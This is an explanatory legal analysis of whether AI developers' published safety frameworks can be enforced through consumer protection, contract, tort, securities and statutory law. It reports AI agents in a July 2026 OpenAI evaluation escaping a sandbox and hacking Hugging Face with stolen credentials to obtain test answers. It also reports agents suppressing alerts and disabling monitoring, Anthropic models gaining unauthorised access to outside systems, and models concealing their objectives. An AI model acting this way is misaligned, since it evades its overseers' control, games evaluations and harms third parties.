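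The state's attorney general can sue without showing that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so a first offence could be much more expensive than under the FTC Act.

Private plaintiffs once had nearly as much freedom to sue, though they could not collect penalties. Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him personally. California's voters changed the law in 2004, after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses on behalf of people who had lost nothing. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice.

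In the *Tobacco II* cases (2009), brought by smokers who said that cigarette companies had misled them, the California Supreme Court interpreted "as a result of" to mean that people who bring a class action over a misleading statement must show that they relied on it themselves. The other members of the class do not have to show this. The statement need not have been the only reason for the purchase, and someone who saw a long advertising campaign need not identify the particular advertisements that persuaded them.

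Even so, these requirements would rule out most people who might sue over a broken framework. Someone who uses a free chatbot has paid nothing. A subscriber would have to show that the developer's promises about, for example, the security of its model weights influenced the decision to subscribe, and hardly any could truthfully say so. A developer might also avoid the *Tobacco II* exception for long campaigns, because a framework on a website is not much like decades of cigarette advertising.

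Customers suing Anthropic over its subscriptions can point to a numerical claim about something they paid for, which plaintiffs in a case over a safety framework would usually lack. They allege that the company sold plans as giving five or 20 times the usage of a cheaper plan when they gave far less, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. In November a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it continue, calling the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The customers still have to prove their case.

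### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important test of these laws for frontier AI arose from an accident during a safety evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

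California says that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they had been given. The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later, and announced it on 21 July.

OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI then made its test environments more isolated, tightened limits on internet access and increased monitoring.

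### *People v. OpenAI*

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, civil penalties, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

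Bonta alleges that OpenAI was deceptive when it "assured the public" that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, because it deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and tested models. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, but did not follow its own internal policies.

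Bonta's nuisance argument depends on what OpenAI did. He argues that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment threatens anyone with an internet-connected computer. He could make this argument even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety.

Breaking an internal policy is not deception by itself. If OpenAI never published the policy, the breach is evidence of carelessness, and it helps the deception claim only by showing that the company's public description of its practices was wrong. Bonta will therefore have to identify particular public statements and show what they led people to believe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not be the best place to find such statements. It required safeguards during development only for models at, or forecast to reach, the Critical level, and OpenAI gave no model that rating until September. A careful reader would not have learned from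 it that every test was tightly controlled. OpenAI's statements elsewhere about sandboxes and monitoring may be more useful to the state.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI deceived by omission. He alleges that it told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, that most of the cases the company identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. That may be a defence, because an omission is deceptive only if the missing facts would have mattered, or if what the company did publish gave the impression that the list was complete. The case may therefore depend on what happened in the other incidents, which Bonta complains OpenAI won't tell him. Johnson (2026), in *California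 sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports his allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily summarised, redacted messages.

Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions the company's report in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The report is strong evidence that the monitoring was weak, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading, unless the monitoring had the same weaknesses when OpenAI made them. The state has to show that the statements gave a false impression at the time, but not that the company knew.

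OpenAI replies that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. It says it has published detailed technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The comparison with other developers is a complaint about fairness and has little bearing on deception, since a misleading statement is still misleading when competitors have the same problem. It may matter more for nuisance, where a court could consider how a reasonable developer behaves.

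The size of any penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

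The caption of the OpenAI complaint cites only unfair competition and nuisance. Bonta could have added the state's separate false advertising law, which carries its own penalties. The California Attorney General used that law alongside the unfair competition law in a case against Hyundai. Bonta can still rely on misleading statements without it, but leaving it out is consistent with a case in which the statements support a broader complaint about conduct.

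The case was at an early stage at the end of November. A 23 November Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, repeats Bonta's accusations and mentions no court ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October can more easily point to an audience of consumers, because their cases are mainly about a product that millions of people use. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own courts under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

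Eight U.S. states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). These claims concern what OpenAI told consumers or left out, unlike the allegations about the product's design, which concern the company's conduct. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, combined the two, saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

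The word "safe" on its own may be too general to be a factual claim. The omission argument avoids this problem, because a company that calls a product safe while knowing of a specific danger has left out something parents would want to know. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says no system can be perfect. It could cite these features to argue that its general statements were fair, but they would not answer an allegation that it concealed a particular risk.

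Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This is a surprisingly large request for cases that are mostly about a chatbot. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents would naturally order it to correct the statements or change the product, but would need a further reason to control its research.

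Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. PPC Land counts ten claims in the lawsuit, including separate claims for deceptive, unfair and unconscionable acts. Three months later, Florida requested an order that would stop OpenAI from building new models unless outsiders supervised the work. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. OpenAI said that after this filing it paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If the filing was the reason, Florida got the kind of halt that a safety framework is supposed to produce before any ruling was made.

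The eight states suing OpenAI have some reason for optimism. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that *The Platformer*, a technology newsletter, describes their approach as one that won $942 million from Meta. But 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, while this group has only eight, seven of them Republicans. No report so far describes a ruling in the eight cases.

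### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has not accused any frontier developer of breaking a safety framework. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators are comparing what the companies told customers with what they did, because those materials would be of little use if the only question were whether the models were dangerous.

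On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demand is part of an investigation, which the agency may close without bringing a charge.

The FTC could also bring an unfairness case, since Section 5 bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face's customers could hardly have protected themselves against OpenAI's experiments, so unfairness fits that attack better than deception does. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury, which might be difficult with five datasets and little reported damage.

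### A lawsuit that treats the warnings as true

Four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the same California statute as Bonta but hardly depends on deception. The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and say the defendants "are not wrong".

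Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack third parties, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

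Because the case is about conduct, the plaintiffs probably do not need to show that they relied on anything the companies said, but they must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held in California Medical Association v. Aetna that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare the lawsuit. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI may be able to show that they diverted resources in this way.

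The merits look harder. A practice is unlawful under this statute only if it breaks another law. Hacking clearly does, but it is much less obvious which law prohibits building an AI system that can improve itself, so the case will have to rely largely on the nuisance argument. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry's research because of risks that have not yet materialised. By 13 November none of the defendants had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

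In the two Californian lawsuits, Bonta accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public too much, while the nonprofits use OpenAI's warnings as evidence that it should stop. A company could avoid both kinds of claim by saying very little, but that would leave the public worse informed. Under deception law, at least, an accurate warning is safe, and a company can reduce its legal risk by describing its safeguards accurately.

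### Do promises about research matter to customers?

Developers have a serious objection to this use of consumer law. They address their frameworks to governments, researchers and the public, and much of the content concerns experiments done before there is anything to sell. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT to plan a holiday has no particular stake in how OpenAI isolates its test environments. On this view, the promises are not material to any purchase, and treating them as sales talk would punish companies for taking part in a public debate.

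The point about audience is the weaker half of the objection. Nike wrote to newspapers and university presidents, but the California court still found that it was speaking partly to its customers. AI developers sell to hospitals, banks and governments, whose staff may read frameworks and system cards before they buy. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* advises companies to treat any description of their controls on public pages or in security questionnaires as a claim that a regulator could check against internal records. Consumer law would be much harder to apply to a promise that a developer made privately and only to ministers.

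Showing that customers care about research is harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, and the attack did not make ChatGPT work worse. But people often care how a company makes a product even if they could not tell the difference by using it. The FTC publishes guidance on environmental claims and treats false ones as deceptive, even though a factory's pollution may harm people who never bought its products. In a 2011 case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A.", the California Supreme Court accepted that customers who bought the locks because of the label had lost money if the label was false, however well the locks worked.

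These examples show that claims about how a company works can be material, but not that a particular sentence in a safety framework is. A subscriber may never see the framework, unlike a shopper who sees the label on a lock. The presumption that express claims are material helps the FTC, though a developer can try to rebut it with evidence that its customers didn't know or care about the claim. An enforcer could answer with surveys or the developer's own sales records. If the marketing materials the FTC has demanded show that a company used its framework to win customers, the company will struggle to argue that customers had no interest in it.

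## What users, injured people and investors can claim

The FTC or a state can sue over a misleading safety statement on behalf of people who never read it. A private person seeking compensation usually has to show that the developer had an obligation to them in particular and that they suffered a loss because it failed to meet that obligation. Users, people injured by a model and investors would show this in different ways.

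### Contracts and offers to the public

Someone who pays for Claude or ChatGPT has a contract with the developer, so the simplest way to enforce a safety framework would be to show that it is part of that contract. American courts generally read an outside document into a contract only if the contract clearly refers to it and the customer could easily find it. Consumer software terms usually make such a claim difficult by stating that the written terms are the whole agreement, that the service comes without guarantees, and that the company's liability is limited to roughly what the customer has paid. A large hospital could use its bargaining power, which an individual subscriber lacks, to insist on a clause binding the developer to the framework as it stood on the day of signing.

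A user might argue instead that the framework is an offer to the public. In a unilateral contract, one side makes a promise and the other accepts it by doing what is required, such as returning a lost dog for a reward. The classic example is the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892). The company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks, and that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and won her £100. The company argued that nobody should have taken the advertisement seriously, but the deposit was evidence that it meant the promise.

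Unlike the smoke ball company, which asked its customers to do something, OpenAI asks nobody to do anything in return for halting work on a dangerous model. A subscriber could claim to have accepted the offer by subscribing, but would at least need to have known about it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA for security research, despite a privacy policy on its website. Passengers sued for breach of contract, among other things. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the contract claim, partly because general statements of policy are not usually contracts and partly because the passengers did not say they had read the privacy policy.

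Employees have had more success with such claims. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court treated a company's job security policy as a unilateral contract that managers had accepted by staying in their jobs. But it held, four to three, that the company could end the policy after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and didn't take away benefits already earned. If a developer's framework counted as a contract, the developer could presumably withdraw it on similar terms, which would still give users more notice than Anthropic promises now.

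### Promissory estoppel, element by element

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise without a contract if someone foreseeably relied on it and injustice would follow otherwise. American courts usually start from section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It has four elements:

1. Someone made a promise. California's courts add that its terms must be clear and unambiguous.
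2. The maker should reasonably have expected the promise to make the person receiving it, or a third person, act or hold back from acting.
3. It did have that effect.
4. Only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice.

The court may also limit the remedy, often to what the claimant spent because of the promise.

Suppose a hospital spends $2 million fitting its systems around a model because the developer's framework includes a promise to run a security test before every release. The developer then releases an update without the test. "We will test every release" is clear enough to meet the first element, while "we will sufficiently reduce the risk" probably is not. The developer would struggle to deny expecting customers to act on a document it shows them. Its right to amend the framework would not help if it had not announced a change.

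To meet the third element, the hospital needs evidence such as a memo in which its purchasing officer gave the promise as a reason for choosing this model. An ordinary subscriber who never read the framework cannot meet this element. I expect a business customer to struggle most with the fourth, because the judge may ask why a hospital with its own lawyers did not put the promise in the contract. If the hospital won, it might recover some of the $2 million but probably not the savings it had hoped to make.

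A developer cannot defeat a promissory estoppel claim under section 90 just by showing that it never meant to make a contract. In 1982 Dan Cohen, a political consultant, gave two Minnesota newspapers damaging court records about a candidate, and their reporters promised not to name him as their source. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. Minnesota's highest court thought that neither side had meant to form a contract, but in 1992 it upheld an award of $200,000 on the basis of promissory estoppel.

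Cohen had a promise made to him personally, as did Cecilia Barnes in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Her former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and a Yahoo executive personally promised her that the company would deal with them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Barnes pursue a claim based on that promise. It added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough, and that to avoid liability a company "need only disclaim any intention to be bound".

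Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", which is not quite a disclaimer of legal obligation, because people make nearly all promises voluntarily. Its transparency page, updated in July 2026, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. "Working towards" suggests that Anthropic does not think it is legally bound, and its lawyers could use the phrase to argue that.

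### The Wal-Mart workers

*Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores*, which the Ninth Circuit also decided in 2009, is the most discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to enforce a company's published standards. The plaintiffs worked for Wal-Mart suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code of conduct that required suppliers to follow local law on matters such as pay, working hours and forced labour, and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect their factories. The workers alleged that suppliers routinely broke the code, that Wal-Mart knew it, and that only 8% of its inspections in 2004 were unannounced.

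Workers at the factories of Wal-Mart's suppliers argued that they were third-party beneficiaries of the supply contracts, meaning people outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties made it partly for their benefit. The court upheld the dismissal of their case. The suppliers had promised decent conditions, but the court read the contracts as giving Wal-Mart a right to inspect the factories and no duty to do so, so the workers had no promise by Wal-Mart to enforce. Their negligence claims failed too, because Wal-Mart had taken on no duty to protect them.

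AI developers have promised more than Wal-Mart did. When Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its protections, it is describing its own future conduct, and a court could not dismiss that as merely reserving a right. But the Wal-Mart workers could point to a signed contract that included the code. A framework on a website is not a contract, so a third party has no contract to claim under until a customer writes the framework into an agreement.

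Even then, outsiders would have trouble enforcing the contract. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California lets a third party sue only if benefiting that party was a motivating purpose of the contract and the lawsuit fits what the contracting parties reasonably expected. A hospital buys an AI model mainly to get its work done, and business contracts commonly state that nobody else may enforce them. The White House accord of September has a more public purpose, but the government probably gave nothing in exchange for the companies' promises.

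### Musk's claim on OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is probably the closest thing yet to a trial of an AI company's early promises. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit committed to developing AI safely. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, he alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took the $38 million he donated and built an $800 billion for-profit business that abandoned the mission. At trial he claimed breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment.

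After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors decided on 18 May 2026, in about two hours, that Musk had sued too late (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). They never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*). The verdict was advisory (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026)).

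The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. That seems right, though Musk could have sued earlier. He knew what the founders had said, had donated because of it and could afford any lawyer. Hardly anyone with a complaint about a safety framework will have all these advantages.

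Time limits will also matter for claims about frameworks. The date when an observer should have noticed a change is much less open to argument when a developer openly amends its framework than when an organisation drifts away from its mission over several years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that dates every revision since September 2023, so a court could easily work out when a claimant should have known that a promise was gone. If a developer breaks a promise secretly, California's courts will often count the time limit only from when the claimant had reason to suspect it.

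### People whom a model injures

An injured person may not need to rely on a company's promise, because negligence law requires the company to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm to people it could foreseeably hurt, whatever it has published. The company's framework may create an additional duty, and it may help to show that the company was careless.

The additional duty comes from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A person who undertakes a service for someone else, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect a third person, must perform it with reasonable care. In a typical case, an insurer carelessly inspects a factory's boilers for the owner, and one explodes. An injured worker can sue the insurer if the careless inspection increased the danger, if the insurer had taken over a duty that the owner owed the worker, or if the owner or the worker had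 relied on the inspection.

A developer that tests its own model does not fit this neatly, because it is unclear whether it is serving its customers or the governments to which it made its commitments at Seoul. Courts also read undertakings narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court held that this research did not amount to undertaking to make the implants safe. A developer could similarly argue that testing its model for one kind of hacking did not amount to undertaking to prevent harm from a different ability.

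Section 324A also covers only physical harm to people or things, which excludes many of the incidents that have caused alarm so far. The nonprofits led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund allege in their November complaint that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. None of these allegations describes physical injury or property damage.

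To show carelessness, a claimant can compare what the developer did with what it had said it would do and with what other developers do, but neither comparison is decisive. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told the jurors that they could treat the store's manual as showing what the company regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that jurors may consider a company's rules but must judge the company by what a reasonable person would do, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

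The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the Atlantic coast in 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He reasoned that an industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

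A developer that skips a safety test that all its competitors run will look careless. If none of them runs the test, the developer can say so in its defense, but a judge or jury may still decide that all of them should have. That possibility is important in this industry, whose safety frameworks scored poorly against Stelling and colleagues' criteria.

### A skipped test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test the hacking abilities of every model before release, but then releases one without doing so because a competitor is about to launch. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers for two days. During the shutdown, a patient who has never used the model or heard of the framework has a stroke. Doctors cannot scan her in time, and she is left permanently disabled.

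| Her claim | What she must show | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer promised her the test in exchange for something | She gave the developer nothing |
| Third-party beneficiary | A contract between the developer and the hospital required the test, partly to benefit patients | The hospital may not be a customer, and its contract may exclude claims by others |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone foreseeably relied on the promise, and she suffered an injustice as a result | She did not rely on it, and the hospital probably did not either |
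| Section 324A | The developer undertook the test to protect people like her, and skipping it increased the danger or someone relied on it | The test may count as the developer's own internal precaution |
| Ordinary negligence | Releasing the model untested was unreasonable and caused her injury | A criminal came between the release and the injury, and the test might not have prevented it |

*Paz v. State of California* (2000) would be an obstacle to the patient's claim under section 324A. A property developer was late installing required traffic lights at a dangerous junction, and a motorcyclist was hurt in a collision there. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. The AI developer would argue that skipping a test likewise adds no danger. The patient has a good reply, because the AI developer built and released the model,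 whereas the property developer had not created the junction's dangers.

That reply is really an argument for ordinary negligence, which is her best claim. The framework supports that claim even though she never read it, because it shows that the developer foresaw this kind of attack, knew of a precaution and considered it worth taking. The developer would struggle to call the criminal's conduct unforeseeable after writing a policy about it, although courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime.

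Causation is harder to prove, because she has to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented her injury. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the dangerous ability, and a 60% chance that the safeguards added as a result would have stopped this criminal. The chance that testing would have prevented her injury is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so she would lose even though each step is more likely than not. The figure would be lower still if the criminal could have used a competitor's model instead. Because the test was never run, she also lacks the best evidence of what it would have found, and a sympathetic court might count that against the developer.

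People injured while using a model can make similar arguments. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The parents relied mainly on negligence and product liability, neither of which requires a company to have promised anything about its product.

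### What investors can claim

Shareholders can sue over a false statement in a developer's safety framework even if they never read the framework, provided that the statement was public and important to investors. Users and injured people lack this advantage. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have been willing to presume that anyone who buys shares at the market price in an efficient market relies on the company's public statements, because the price reflects them.

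Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of fact and that the investor lost money when the truth came out. The statement must also have been material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the available information. If the company meant to keep a promise when it made it, breaking the promise is not enough by itself. The investor would need a later false statement, such as a system card that wrongly described the promised tests as complete.

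Courts have been sceptical of claims based on codes of conduct. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had filed inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and investors argued that the company's published ethics code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and does not guarantee that everyone will follow it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York took a similar view of a health insurer's general statements that it had policies for complying with the law.

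Investors in Massey Energy sued over the company's safety statements after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 men in 2010. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published accident rates that made it look safer than its competitors. The investors alleged that the rates were false and that the company had hidden serious safety violations. A federal judge in West Virginia let the case proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. Saying that safety came first might not have been enough to sue on by itself, but the accident rates were factual claims that investors could check.

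In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest statement of opinion can still mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that tells investors it believes its safeguards are sufficient, without ever having tested them, takes a similar risk.

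Just before its share offering, Anthropic responded to a former employee's criticism by citing its "strongest safeguards", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. "Strongest" is probably too vague to support a lawsuit. Anthropic also cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and a false statement about those tests would expose it to much greater legal risk.

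### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and trading in its shares was due to begin on 19 November (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week in key test for AI boom* (2026)). A prospectus carries more legal weight than a framework. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under it can recover from the company for a material misstatement, even if the company made it honestly and carefully. The protection Congress gave companies' forecasts in 1995 does not cover initial public offerings.

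This helps to explain the length of Anthropic's risk factors, which run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic concedes that competition could make its models' capabilities "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, partly because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic also says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

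The company is unusually frank about legal risk. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes it as writing that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as a reason to impose stricter requirements on it than on less open competitors. The company adds that any safety incident could seriously damage its business, even if it was not at fault.

An investor who received these written warnings could hardly complain later that nobody had said the safeguards might fail. The warnings are more likely to be vulnerable where they say that something "may" happen, because a company can mislead investors by describing as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on this basis because the company had warned of possible privacy failures without mentioning a flaw it had already found in its Google+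 network. Anthropic avoided this mistake in at least one important respect by disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident, a model changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Before the filing, The State of AI had predicted that frank warnings would give lawyers material to use, while mild ones could conflict with what Anthropic's own staff say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The prospectus uses milder language, mentioning concerns "within our organization" about existential risk. But newspapers had already printed Hubinger's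 estimate, so investors would find it hard to show that Anthropic had hidden it from the market.

The warnings could be more useful to someone like the stroke patient. Anthropic tells investors that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". That disclosure protects Anthropic against shareholders who say they did not know about these risks, but it also gives an injured person good evidence that the company was aware of them.

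### Who has the strongest claim

When a developer has misstated a fact about its safety, the strongest claim usually belongs to investors who bought shares in a public offering whose prospectus contained the misstatement. They don't have to prove that they read it or that anyone meant to deceive them. Their claim covers only the fall in the share price that the misstatement caused. If they paid $100 a share and the price is now $70, but $20 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the company can reduce their damages to $10 a share. Investors have probably lost nothing if a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong.

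People with serious physical injuries could recover far more, but mainly because the developer would owe them reasonable care even without a voluntary commitment. A business customer whose contract includes the framework could sue the developer for breaking the promise itself, which no one else can easily do.

Most members of the public have no contract that includes the framework, did not rely on it, own no shares in the developer and have suffered no injury. When a developer breaks its promise, they become slightly less safe. If skipping a test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, or about 30 cents for each of 330 million Americans. That is too little for anyone to sue over, and American courts rarely compensate people for a risk that has not yet harmed them.

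Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. That would leave the public better informed, but Congress has not given the public a right to sue over a safety framework similar to the right it gave investors in 1933 to sue over a prospectus.

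## Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a developer for breaking its safety framework, though members of the public cannot sue for that alone. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but leaves most of the content to them. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a more demanding one.

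### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the new bill's approach as "very light-touch" because it relied mainly on disclosure.

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about new models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with a very powerful model and no sales would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for neglecting these duties.

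The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

SB 53's framework requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law does not require a framework to address other dangers, such as a chatbot encouraging one user to harm himself.

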